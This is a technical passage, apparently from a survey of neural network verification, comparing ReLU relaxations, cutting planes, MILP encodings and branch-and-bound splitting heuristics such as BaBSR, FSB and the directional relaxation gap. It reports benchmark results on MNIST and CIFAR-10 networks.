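| Copied inputs | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |

Adding the inequalities as needed was about seven times faster than standard big-M, which ran out of time on 79 problems. On a larger network, the new inequalities nearly matched the bounds of Gurobi's full search in orders of magnitude less time. The encoding is ideal for a single neuron, but combining ideal encodings of individual neurons does not generally produce an ideal encoding of the network.

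### Tighter bounds without the indicator

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the same hull without the indicator. Removing it matters for substitution methods, which work with limits on y that are linear in the previous layer's outputs and have no natural place for an indicator. Let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at Lᵢ and all the others are at Uᵢ. Choose I and one further input h so that ℓ(I) is at least 0 and moving h to Lₕ as well makes it negative. Then

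y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ).

In the example with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, the empty set has ℓ = 0.5, and moving either input to 0 makes the pre-activation −0.5. This gives the two inequalities found earlier, y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂. There can still be exponentially many inequalities, but a linear-time routine again finds the most violated one.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers from this result. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, then for three rounds adds the most violated inequality at each neuron and solves again. FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's bounds. Substitution gives only the input at which the bound is largest, so FastC2V runs forward through the relaxed network to recover a value for every neuron. At each neuron where those values violate one of the new inequalities, it uses that inequality as the upper line. It then repeats the substitution and keeps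 the better of the two bounds.

The table gives how many of the first 1,000 test images were verified, with average seconds per image in brackets. Images that a network misclassified do not count. The last row gives the number of images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example.

| Verifier | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
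|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57.2) | 691 (16.3) | 390 (15.3) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (50.5) | 307 (2,824.7) | 743 (24.9) | 373 (38.1) |
| OptC2V | 429 (136.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 771 (102.0) | 398 (104.8) |
| Upper limit | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks tested and was faster on all seven. No method limited to triangles can do better than that LP, so FastC2V's results show that a fast method can exceed this limit while still relaxing each neuron separately. OptC2V verified the most images on every network but took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the LP. On the six-layer network, it still failed to verify about half of the images that might be robust.

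### Between big-M and the hull

An exact solver has to process every inequality at each node of its search, so the tightest encoding is not always the fastest. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, by Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, divides each neuron's inputs into N groups and treats the weighted sum of each group as a single input. This gives the big-M encoding when there is only one group and the hull when every input has its own group. In between, the encoding contains only the inequalities whose subset I is a union of whole groups. There are 2^N of these, and N extra variables per neuron can express them all implicitly. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation tighter.

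The choice of groups also matters. Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and cut the list into blocks of equal size, so that inputs with similar weights share a group. If a weight of 1 shared a group with a weight of 100, one could infer almost nothing about the lighter input from the group's sum. The method solved fewer problems with random groups or with groups that deliberately mixed large and small weights, and big-M with tight bounds outperformed it in both cases.

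Their tests allowed up to one hour per problem. In the first two rows below, the solver searches for the worst margin when the total change across all pixels is at most 5. In the other two, it only checks whether the network is robust within an l-infinity ball. The average times, in brackets, cover the problems that all three encodings solved.

| Problem | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
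| Worst margin, MNIST, two layers of 100 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| Worst margin, CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| Robustness, MNIST, smaller convolutional, ε = 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
| Robustness, CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, ε = 0.010 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |

Overall, Tsay and colleagues report solving 25% more problems, with an average speed-up of 2.2 times. With two groups, their formulation beat big-M throughout the table, but with four groups it did worse than big-M in the last row. On the CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 100, performance declined again from about seven groups onwards.

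Groups also have an advantage over the full hull, which treats a neuron's inputs as varying independently within a box even though they don't after the first layer. When Tsay and colleagues bound a group's sum with an LP over the earlier layers, the bound reflects how the inputs in that group depend on each other.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Even the full hull does not tighten the bound for the constant network from earlier, in which y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, −x) and z = y₁ − y₂ − x is always 0. Each ReLU in that network has only one input, so its hull is the triangle and the relaxed maximum of z remains 0.5. No constraint on a single neuron can express that y₁ − y₂ always equals x.

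Relaxing the two neurons jointly gives z = 0 exactly. The true values of (x, y₁, y₂) lie on two line segments, one from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and the other from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Every point on these segments satisfies y₁ − y₂ = x, so every point in their convex hull does too.

The gain depends on knowing how the pre-activations are related. Salman and colleagues prove that if a verifier has only separate bounds on each pre-activation, the joint hull of a layer is no tighter than the individual triangles. In the example, relaxing the neurons together helps because the two pre-activations always add up to 0. If each could vary freely between −1 and 1, relaxing them together would be no tighter than relaxing them separately.

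Singh, Ganvir and colleagues' verifier kPoly uses this idea, known as k-ReLU, to relax groups of k neurons in the same layer. Larger groups capture more relationships, but k neurons have up to 2^k on/off patterns, so the groups have to stay small. In Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' comparison, which quotes kPoly's published results, kPoly verified 441 images on the MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, against 429 for OptC2V and 201 for the triangle LP. But OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks. Single-neuron hulls and joint relaxations capture different relationships, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them.

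Enlarging the groups until they cover the whole network would remove the error. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so the hull of the whole network would give the true margin. For the same reason, optimising over that hull is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite program captures relationships between neurons without listing on/off patterns. It describes each ReLU by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition requires y to be either 0 or z, so the three conditions together are exact and need no indicator. They contain products of variables, which an LP cannot handle. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier formulation that collects these products in one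 matrix. If the matrix has rank 1, its entries are products of actual numbers and the encoding is exact. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that a matrix of actual products always satisfies.

The example with y₁ + y₂ shows what this gains. For a neuron with bounds −u and u, the triangle's limit is y ≤ (z + u)/2. The semidefinite relaxation implies

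y ≤ (z + √Z)/2,

where Z is the matrix entry that stands for z². In the real network √Z would be |z|, and the limit would be exactly max(0, z). The triangles set √Z to its largest value, 2, for both neurons at once. But the two pre-activations are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose squares add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. The semidefinite program keeps this relationship, so √Z₁ + √Z₂ is at most 2√2 and the bound falls from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

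In the constant network the relaxation gains nothing. The entry for x² can equal 1 even when x = 0, so y₁ can still reach 0.5. The results for both examples are:

| Relaxation | Constant network, maximum of z | Maximum of y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 0.5 | 3 |
| Semidefinite | 0.5 | 2.41 |
| Hull of each neuron | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hull of both neurons together | 0 | 2 |
| Real network | 0 | 2 |

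Salman and colleagues note that an LP bound can be tighter than a semidefinite one, for example when a layer has only one neuron. With many neurons per layer, the semidefinite bound can be much tighter. In the random networks described earlier, the LP bound was 101 times the semidefinite bound after six layers. However, the semidefinite program is large, because its matrix has an entry for every pair of variables in the network.

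Nakagawa and colleagues apply the method to patch attacks, in which an attacker may change only a few regions of an image. An exact encoding would need a binary variable for each region. Their best relaxation instead limits the total size of the changes across all regions. It raised the optimum by 0.34% on average and took less than 3% of the time. It verified 91% of the samples on an adversarially trained network, against at most 70% for earlier methods. The earlier methods allowed changes across the whole image, so they had to rule out more attacks, and the comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of the semidefinite relaxation.

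### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes fractional solutions but keeps all those with binary indicators. The inequalities for subsets of inputs are cuts for a single neuron, but a cut can involve any neurons in the network. MILP solvers routinely generate cuts, and GCP-CROWN takes these and uses them in bound propagation on a graphics processor, without solving an LP. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports that this greatly improves verification of small networks, but that on large ones the MILP solver may reach its time limit before it produces any cuts.

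Zhou and colleagues get cuts from the verifier's own search instead. Suppose branch and bound has proved that no adversarial example exists when neurons 1 and 3 are both off. An ordinary search would close that branch and learn nothing from it about the others. Their method, BICCOS, adds the inequality

a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1,

which excludes the settled combination everywhere else in the search, even where neither neuron has been split. In general, if the settled branch has p neurons on and some others off, the cut requires the sum of the "on" indicators minus the sum of the "off" indicators to be at most p − 1.

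To see the effect, suppose that both neurons have bounds of −0.5 and 1.5. The big-M encoding requires each indicator to satisfy a ≤ 1 + 2z − 2y. Adding the two limits and applying the cut gives

y₁ + y₃ ≤ z₁ + z₃ + 0.5.

At z₁ = z₃ = 0, the two triangles allow residuals of 0.375 each, or 0.75 in total, and the cut lowers the total to 0.5. Without cuts, a fractional indicator's exact value affects nothing else in the problem, but with this cut it links the outputs of two neurons.

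Unlike an ordinary cut, this one can remove real behaviour of the network, because some permitted inputs may turn both neurons off. Excluding these inputs is safe because the search has already proved that none of them is adversarial. The new optimum bounds only the remaining cases, however, so a verifier can use it to decide whether the network is robust but not to measure its worst margin.

A cut from a branch with many split neurons excludes very little. BICCOS, which is part of α,β-CROWN, therefore scores how much each neuron contributed to settling the branch and tries to drop the less important ones, which makes the cut stronger. It also explores several shallow search trees before the main search to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts and verifies more instances than other leading verifiers, including on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks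 that are too large for cuts from a MILP solver.

### Changing the network instead of the relaxation

Networks that compute the same function can have different relaxation errors, so another approach is to look for one on which a simple relaxation is exact. In the extreme case of the constant network, a network with no neurons computes the same function and has no relaxation error.

A less trivial function is the larger of two inputs, which one ReLU can compute as m = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows m to reach 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Adding a second layer that outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − m) leaves the real network's output unchanged, because m never exceeds 1 there. But it makes the relaxation's upper bound exact, because a relaxed ReLU is never negative and so the relaxed output can't exceed 1.

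This works only for the box it was designed for. If both inputs are at most 0.5, the true maximum is 0.5, but the triangle allows m = 0.75 and the second layer has no effect. The hull of the single ReLU doesn't need a second layer. For inputs between 0 and c, it contains the inequality max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ c − x₂, so m is at most c for any c. For this function, tightening the relaxation of a simple network works better than redesigning the network to suit the triangle.

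### Where verifiers now look for tightness

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) also tries to tighten the bound by describing the permitted inputs more accurately. It cites Salman and colleagues' barrier as a reason to concentrate on the last step of substitution, where the verifier maximises a linear expression over the inputs. Standard tools do this over a box, but in control problems the permitted region often has slanted sides or a hole, so the box around it includes inputs that are not permitted. Fit-LRP divides the region into convex pieces and solves one small LP on each.

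In one example, a spacecraft approaching a dock must stay below a speed limit, and the proof requires the maximum of an expression to be negative. Maximising it over the box gives 23.1, at a corner outside the permitted region. Maximising it over the permitted region gives −0.82, which completes the proof without splitting. Yarbrough and colleagues report up to 47 times fewer subproblems and a worst-case time 15 times shorter on their benchmarks. For robustness in an l-infinity ball, the method would gain nothing at the start of the search, because the permitted region is already a box.

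Yarbrough and colleagues also argue that tightening the bounds of intermediate neurons soon brings diminishing returns. Salman and colleagues' results support this for triangle relaxations on an undivided problem, but it is less true during branch and bound, where every split adds a constraint that can narrow l and u for other neurons. Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, uses these constraints to tighten intermediate bounds, and Yarbrough and colleagues note that it cut the number of subproblems by up to 96%. It tightens the bounds with an approximation suited to graphics processors instead of solving an LP for each neuron.

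## Using a spurious solution to choose which neuron to split

Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error, whereas tighter encodings only reduce it. A split replaces the problem with two sub-problems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. In the first, l rises to 0, so the neuron is stable and y = z. In the second, u falls to 0 and y = 0. The peak residual, −lu/(u − l), is 0 in both.

Every permitted input belongs to at least one of the two sub-problems, so the original problem has an adversarial example exactly when at least one sub-problem does. Gokavarapu states this as a proof rule. A verifier can therefore prove the original problem safe by proving both sub-problems safe.

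Each split leaves at least one fewer unstable neuron, so with n unstable neurons no chain of splits is longer than n. Once no unstable neurons are left, no residuals remain, and the LP either verifies the case or returns a genuine adversarial example. The search therefore always ends. This argument requires the bounding method to enforce the split conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, which plain substitution ignores. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that enforces them.

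### One split that works and one that may not

In the example with t = 0.6, the wrong class's margin is max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, 2x) − 0.6, and the relaxation has a spurious maximum of 0.15 at x = 0. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases. If z₁ ≥ 0, its output is x + 0.5 and the margin is at most −0.1. If z₁ ≤ 0, its output is 0 and the margin is at most −0.6. Both bounds are negative, so one split proves robustness.

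The second neuron looks like the better candidate, because its bounds are wider and its peak residual is 1, against 0.375 for the first. But it has a negative weight, so its residual in the relaxed solution is already 0, and splitting it removes an error that did not affect the bound:

| Neuron split | Bound if z ≥ 0 | Bound if z ≤ 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1 | −0.6 | Robust |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.15 | Undecided |
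| Second, with new bounds for the first | −0.1 | −0.1 | Robust |

The last row works because the network has only one input, so fixing the sign of 2x also narrows the range of x + 0.5. Verifiers often don't recalculate such ranges after a split. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues compute the intermediate bounds once, before any split, because updating thousands of them for every sub-problem would take too long. They found that the time saved outweighed the looser bounds.

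A verifier could split the range of an input instead of a neuron. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that this is inefficient when there are many inputs, as with images. It also notes that the number of sub-problems is usually a good measure of total work. The choice of neuron affects that number most near the top of the search, where a useless split can double the work below it.

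### Refinement from spurious counterexamples

The idea of using a failed proof to decide what to refine comes from model checking, the automated verification of hardware and software. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). A verifier checks a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the verifier finds a violation, it tests it on the real system. If the violation is spurious, the verifier uses it to make the model more precise and tries again.

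Pulina and Tacchella brought abstraction and refinement to neural networks in 2010 with a method that verified sigmoid networks by refining a partition. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first work on verifying neural networks.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplify the network by merging neurons. The requirement in their setting is that the output never exceeds a threshold, so the merged network's output must never be lower than the real one's. They first replace each neuron with up to four copies, so that each copy has outgoing weights of one sign and raising its value moves the network's output in one known direction. Copies of the same kind in the same layer can then merge. For example, the two neurons in

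8·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 4·max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

become the single neuron 12·max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), which keeps the larger weight on each input and adds the outgoing weights. The result is at least as large as the original whenever x₁ and x₂ are non-negative.

If the merged network has a spurious counterexample, the method separates one original neuron from its group. It compares each neuron with the merged one by multiplying the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in their values at the counterexample, and separates the neuron with the largest product. In one example, three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. Their largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron leaves the group. The process must end, because enough separations leave no merged neurons.

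Elboher and colleagues tested this on 90 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. With a limit of 20 hours per query, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, solved 35 queries by itself and 58 with merging. On the queries solved both ways, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final merged networks had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310, so the speed-up did not come simply from having fewer neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest the networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

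Merging changes the weights, but Marabou still treats each remaining ReLU exactly. Yang and colleagues apply refinement to relaxed ReLUs, and use all the spurious solutions rather than one. Their tool, DeepSRGR, takes DeepPoly's constraints and adds the assumption that a violation exists. It then solves linear programs to find how far each input and each unstable neuron can still vary, and runs DeepPoly again with the narrower bounds.

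One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5. The property to verify is y₂ > y₁. DeepPoly proves only that y₂ − y₁ is at least −0.5. Assuming y₂ ≤ y₁ restricts x₁ to between −1 and 0 and x₂ to between −1 and −2/3. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ then lies between −1/3 and 1 instead of −2 and 2. With these bounds, DeepPoly proves that y₂ − y₁ is at least 0.25. This contradicts the assumption, so no violation exists.

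On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, DeepPoly verified 72 of the 200 cases and DeepSRGR verified 127. DeepSRGR's average time per image ranged from 781 to 8,960 seconds, depending on the network, and solving LPs took most of that time. DeepSRGR never splits a neuron, so it can stop without an answer. On the smallest network, it left 15 images undecided with a limit of 5 rounds. Raising the limit to 20 settled two of them, and raising it to 50 settled no more.

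### BaBSR and FSB

Reluplex uses an early form of solution-guided splitting. It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the violated ReLU constraints one at a time. It chooses which neurons to split by how often their constraints have been violated, as *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes.

Most later methods instead estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used, BaBSR, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). Let c be the coefficient of a neuron's output when substitution reaches its layer, b its bias, s = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's top edge, and p = −lu/(u − l) its peak residual. With upper and lower lines of equal slope, as in Fast-Lin, the neuron adds c·s·b + max(c, 0)·p to the constant part of the bound. Fixing the neuron off changes this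 contribution to 0, and fixing it on changes it to c·b. The estimated improvements are therefore

off: c·s·b + max(c, 0)·p,

on: c·s·b + max(c, 0)·p − c·b.

BaBSR scores each neuron by the absolute value of the smaller estimate and splits the neuron with the highest score. In the example with t = 0.6, the first neuron has c = 1, b = 0.5, s = 0.75 and p = 0.375. Its estimates, 0.75 and 0.25, exactly match the falls in the LP's bound from 0.15 to −0.6 and from 0.15 to −0.1. The second neuron has a negative coefficient and no bias, so both of its estimates are 0. BaBSR therefore correctly chooses the first neuron.

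The estimates are rougher in deeper networks because they leave out how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers. This shortcut makes BaBSR fast, since it can score every neuron in a single backward pass.

De Palma and colleagues' filtered smart branching (FSB) takes more time for each decision. It selects up to two candidates from each layer, one with the best score from a modified version of BaBSR's formula and one with the largest max(c, 0)·p. It then computes actual bounds for both halves of each candidate split and chooses the candidate whose worse half has the best bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), α,β-CROWN by default uses a version of FSB that tests the k neurons with the highest BaBSR scores.

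Computing the bounds also identifies splits that loosen them. When a fixed rule sets the slope of the lower line, narrowing a neuron's range can make part of its relaxation looser. Yang and colleagues give the example of a neuron with bounds of −2 and 3, for which DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ z. If the upper bound falls to 1, DeepPoly switches to y ≥ 0, which allows an output of 0 at z = 1, where the earlier line required at least 1.

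*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses a simpler score, max(c, 0)·p, with coefficients from the verifier's latest bound. Like BaBSR, this score uses a neuron's peak error, which occurs at z = 0, even if z is far from 0 in the relaxed solution.

### The directional relaxation gap

In March 2026, Li and colleagues proposed measuring the error at the spurious counterexample instead. Liao and colleagues had already criticised BaBSR and FSB for ignoring the values in the relaxed solution. Liao and colleagues use those values to choose which neurons to encode exactly.

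Li and colleagues call the counterexample a witness, x\*. It is the corner of the input box at which the substitution bound, w·x + b, is largest, so each input takes its highest value if its coefficient in w is positive and its lowest value if the coefficient is negative. (The paper minimises the correct class's margin, which reverses the signs.) The verifier runs the network on x\* and, if the violation is spurious, scores each unstable neuron by

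|c| × (u(z\* − l)/(u − l) − max(0, z\*)) if c is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where z\* is the neuron's pre-activation at the witness. The bracket is the height of the triangle at z\*. Li and colleagues call it the directional relaxation gap (DRG), because it counts only if the coefficient pushes y up towards the triangle's top edge.

If c is negative, the bound uses the lower line, y ≥ αz. By adjusting α during optimisation, α,β-CROWN can reduce this error without a split. It cannot adjust the top edge, which depends only on l and u, so Li and colleagues reserve splits for errors there. This agrees with the result that the best slopes give the same bound as the LP over full triangles, in which no output falls below max(0, z).

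In their example, two neurons have equal weights. Neuron A has bounds of −2 and 18, and z = 8 at the witness. The top edge of its relaxation is at 9 there and its real output is 8, so the gap is 1. Neuron B has bounds of −4 and 4, and z = 0 at the witness. Its top edge is at 2 and its real output is 0, so the gap is 2. Choosing the neuron with the wider range would select A, although splitting B removes twice as much error at the witness.

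The example is a good argument against choosing by width, but not against BaBSR. The peak residuals are 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so with equal weights and no biases BaBSR would also choose B. If B instead had z = 3 at the witness, its gap would be only 0.5, so DRG would choose A, while BaBSR would still choose B.

### Results for the directional relaxation gap

Li and colleagues added their score to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network:

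| Network | Method | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time | Median time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 s | 8.12 s | 0% |
| | DRG | 8 | 0 | 7.07 s | 7.04 s | 0% |
| | FSB | 6 | 0 | 10.27 s | 10.29 s | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 s | 4.39 s | 3% |
| | DRG | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 s | 3.04 s | 4% |
| | FSB | 19,768 | 3 | 19.61 s | 3.43 s | 2% |
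| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.66 s | 3.93 s | 5% |
| | DRG | 48,757 | 50 | 29.37 s | 3.61 s | 4% |
| | FSB | 34,936 | 32 | 26.11 s | 4.37 s | 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 | 0 | 8.53 s | 0.62 s | 1% |
| | DRG | 996 | 0 | 9.64 s | 0.62 s | 1% |
| | FSB | 651 | 0 | 8.40 s | 0.72 s | 1% |

Compared with BaBSR, DRG lowered the mean number of branches on two networks and raised it on the other two. On the Deep network, the mean fell from 1,699 to 8, but BaBSR's median there was only 1, so a small number of hard queries account for nearly all of the difference. The mean time fell by only 28%.

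On the Wide network, DRG needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the queries, but its mean was 58% higher because it needed far more on a few queries.

FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on all but Deep, even though its decisions take more computation. DRG had the lowest median time, or tied for it, on all four. DRG therefore seems to suit typical queries, while FSB works better on hard ones.

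Li and colleagues also replaced parts of their score to see which parts mattered. The table shows the mean number of branches:

| Score | CIFAR-10 Deep | CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Real network's gradient × gap at the witness | 310,939 | 695,209 |
| Coefficient × peak residual | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Coefficient × gap at the centre of the box | 11 | 79,847 |
| Coefficient × gap at the witness | 8 | 52,884 |

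The coefficients from the relaxation matter most. The real network's gradient is zero for any neuron that is off at the witness, even if that neuron's relaxation error affects the bound. The centre of the box worked almost as well as the witness on the Deep network. On the Wide network, using the witness took a third fewer branches than using the centre, but BaBSR took fewer on average than every version.

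The evidence for ignoring the lower line is more consistent. Li and colleagues compared their score with one that counts both kinds of error, on the queries that both versions solved. Ignoring the lower line reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide, and from 976 to 9 on Deep. This result may not carry over to verifiers that keep the slope of the lower line fixed, since they cannot reduce the lower line's error by other means.

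### Whether one witness can mislead the search

A spurious solution is a single input from one relaxation, but a split chosen from it applies to every sub-problem below that split. If the next relaxation has its maximum at a different input, the split may have removed an error that no longer matters.

The witness can also be a poor guide to the current relaxation. In the example with t = 0.6, the corners of the box are x = −1 and x = 1. The first neuron is at its lower bound at one corner and its upper bound at the other, so its gap is 0 at both. The second neuron has a negative coefficient, so its score is 0 too. DRG therefore has no basis for choosing between them. BaBSR chooses correctly, and the LP's own solution, x = 0, has a gap of 0.25. This is an extreme case, because with a single input every unstable first-layer neuron is at one of its bounds at each corner. With hundreds of pixels,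 the corner that maximises the margin will rarely take a particular neuron to its bound.

Another problem is that, after the first split, the formula for the witness can return an input that the sub-problem excludes. The formula uses only the box of inputs, not the conditions from earlier splits. In the example, fixing z₁ ≥ 0 leaves only inputs with x ≥ −0.5, but the formula can still return x = −1. The score would then measure errors at an excluded input.

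These problems can only make the search longer. They cannot cause a false proof, because any choice of neuron gives two sub-problems that cover the original. The verifier also computes a new witness for each sub-problem, so it does not have to rely on a misleading one for long. A few poor early choices that produced very large search trees could explain the results on the Wide network, but Li and colleagues do not examine those queries, so the cause could be something else.

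*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) addresses the same weakness in all methods that choose from local information. Davis, Zhou and colleagues describe FSB as looking one split ahead, and extend this to two splits near the top of the search, where a poor choice does the most harm. In Marabou, they score each trial split by counting how many other neurons become stable in its two halves. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), which favours balanced splits. Stabilising five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8.

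Trial splits can also identify neurons that the verifier never needs to split. If a neuron is on in both halves of a trial split, it is on throughout the original problem. Davis and colleagues use this information in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where narrower ranges can produce looser bounds. They report consistent speed-ups in both verifiers and up to 57% more solved queries.

Lookahead could make a misleading witness less harmful. A verifier could use DRG to shortlist candidates and then compute the bounds for each, as FSB does with its own scores. Li and colleagues do not test this combination.

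## Encoding only some neurons exactly

A partial MILP uses an exact encoding for a set X of unstable neurons chosen in advance and leaves the splitting to a MILP solver, whereas branch and bound chooses one neuron at a time to split. The encoding keeps the four big-M inequalities for every unstable neuron, requires a ∈ {0, 1} for the neurons in X, and allows 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 for the others. It is the LP when X is empty and the exact MILP when X contains every unstable neuron.

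A partial MILP is sound for any X, because every real behaviour of the network still satisfies its constraints. Its maximum lies between the true maximum and the LP's. Adding a neuron to X can lower the MILP's maximum but never raise it.

An encoding that is exact only for the neurons in X can still return spurious solutions, because neurons outside X can have residuals. In the constant network, z = y₁ − y₂ − x is always 0, but the LP allows values from −0.5 to 0.5. Making y₁ exact lowers the maximum to 0 but leaves the minimum at −0.5, where y₂ is 0.5 instead of 0. Making y₂ exact raises the minimum to 0 but leaves the maximum at 0.5. The best choice of X therefore depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding and whether it is computing an upper or lower bound.

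With |X| binary indicators, the solver may have to solve up to 2^|X| LPs. Liao and colleagues measured the actual cost on one image and an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons (MNIST 5×100). They computed bounds for the neurons in the third layer while varying the size of X:

| Binary indicators | Time | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
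| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

The time grows slowly up to about 20 indicators and then much faster. The first 29 indicators achieve 88% of the narrowing that all 116 achieve, in 11% of the time, so a small X is attractive if the verifier can find the right neurons.

### Bounds computed neuron by neuron

A small X would not be enough to verify a deep network in one step, because too many neurons outside it would still have errors. Liao and colleagues therefore go through the network layer by layer and compute l and u for each neuron with its own partial MILP, choosing a new X each time. The bounds for one layer shrink the triangles in the problems for the next. The problems for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel.

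With N neurons and K binary indicators per problem, the worst case is on the order of N·2^K LPs, while one exact MILP for the whole network could need 2^N LPs. On MNIST 5×100, the first layer needs no indicators because interval arithmetic is exact there. The later hidden layers get about 48, 21, 11 and 6 indicators per neuron, and the output layer gets about 14. The number falls across the hidden layers because deeper neurons' problems contain more layers, so each LP takes longer.

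Huang, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Divide and Slide*, had already refined bounds layer by layer. They encode only a window of layers before the target neuron, which keeps the problems small and the bounds valid. According to Liao and colleagues, this method can make neurons exact only in the layer immediately before the target, and it ranks them by |w|(u − l), the size of the outgoing weight times the width of the range. This ranking can waste indicators, because when the verifier is maximising the target, a neuron with a negative weight already takes its correct value in the LP, however wide its range.

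### The solution-aware score

To choose X, Liao and colleagues solve the LP once for each bound and look at where its solution breaks the ReLU rule. Suppose the verifier is maximising the pre-activation of some target neuron. For a neuron in the layer just before it, with weight w into the target, the score is

w × (y − max(0, z)),

the weight times the residual in the LP's solution. If w is negative, the residual is 0 and so is the score.

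For a neuron two layers back, the effect on the target passes through the neurons in between. Let r be the earlier neuron's residual. Correcting its output lowers it by r, which changes the pre-activation z_b of a neuron b in the next layer by δ = −w_ab·r, where w_ab is the weight from the earlier neuron to b. How much b's output changes depends on its own weight into the target, w_b, and on where it is in the LP's solution:

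- If w_b is positive, the LP puts b on the top edge of its triangle, so its output changes by δ·u/(u − l), with b's own bounds.
- If w_b is negative and z_b is at least 0, b's output equals z_b. It changes by δ, except that it cannot fall below 0.
- If w_b is negative and z_b is below 0, b's output is 0. It changes only if δ lifts z_b above 0, and then only by the part above 0.

The score is the resulting fall in the target, which is −Σ w_b × (change in b's output).

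In every case in the next table, both neurons have bounds of −1 and 1. The earlier neuron has z = 0 and a relaxed output of 0.5, so r = 0.5.

| w_ab | w_b | z_b in the LP's solution | Change in b's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues also adapted the BaBSR and FSB scores to this task, calling them "global" scores. Neither score uses the LP's solution, so both would be 0.25 in every row.

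### What the score guarantees

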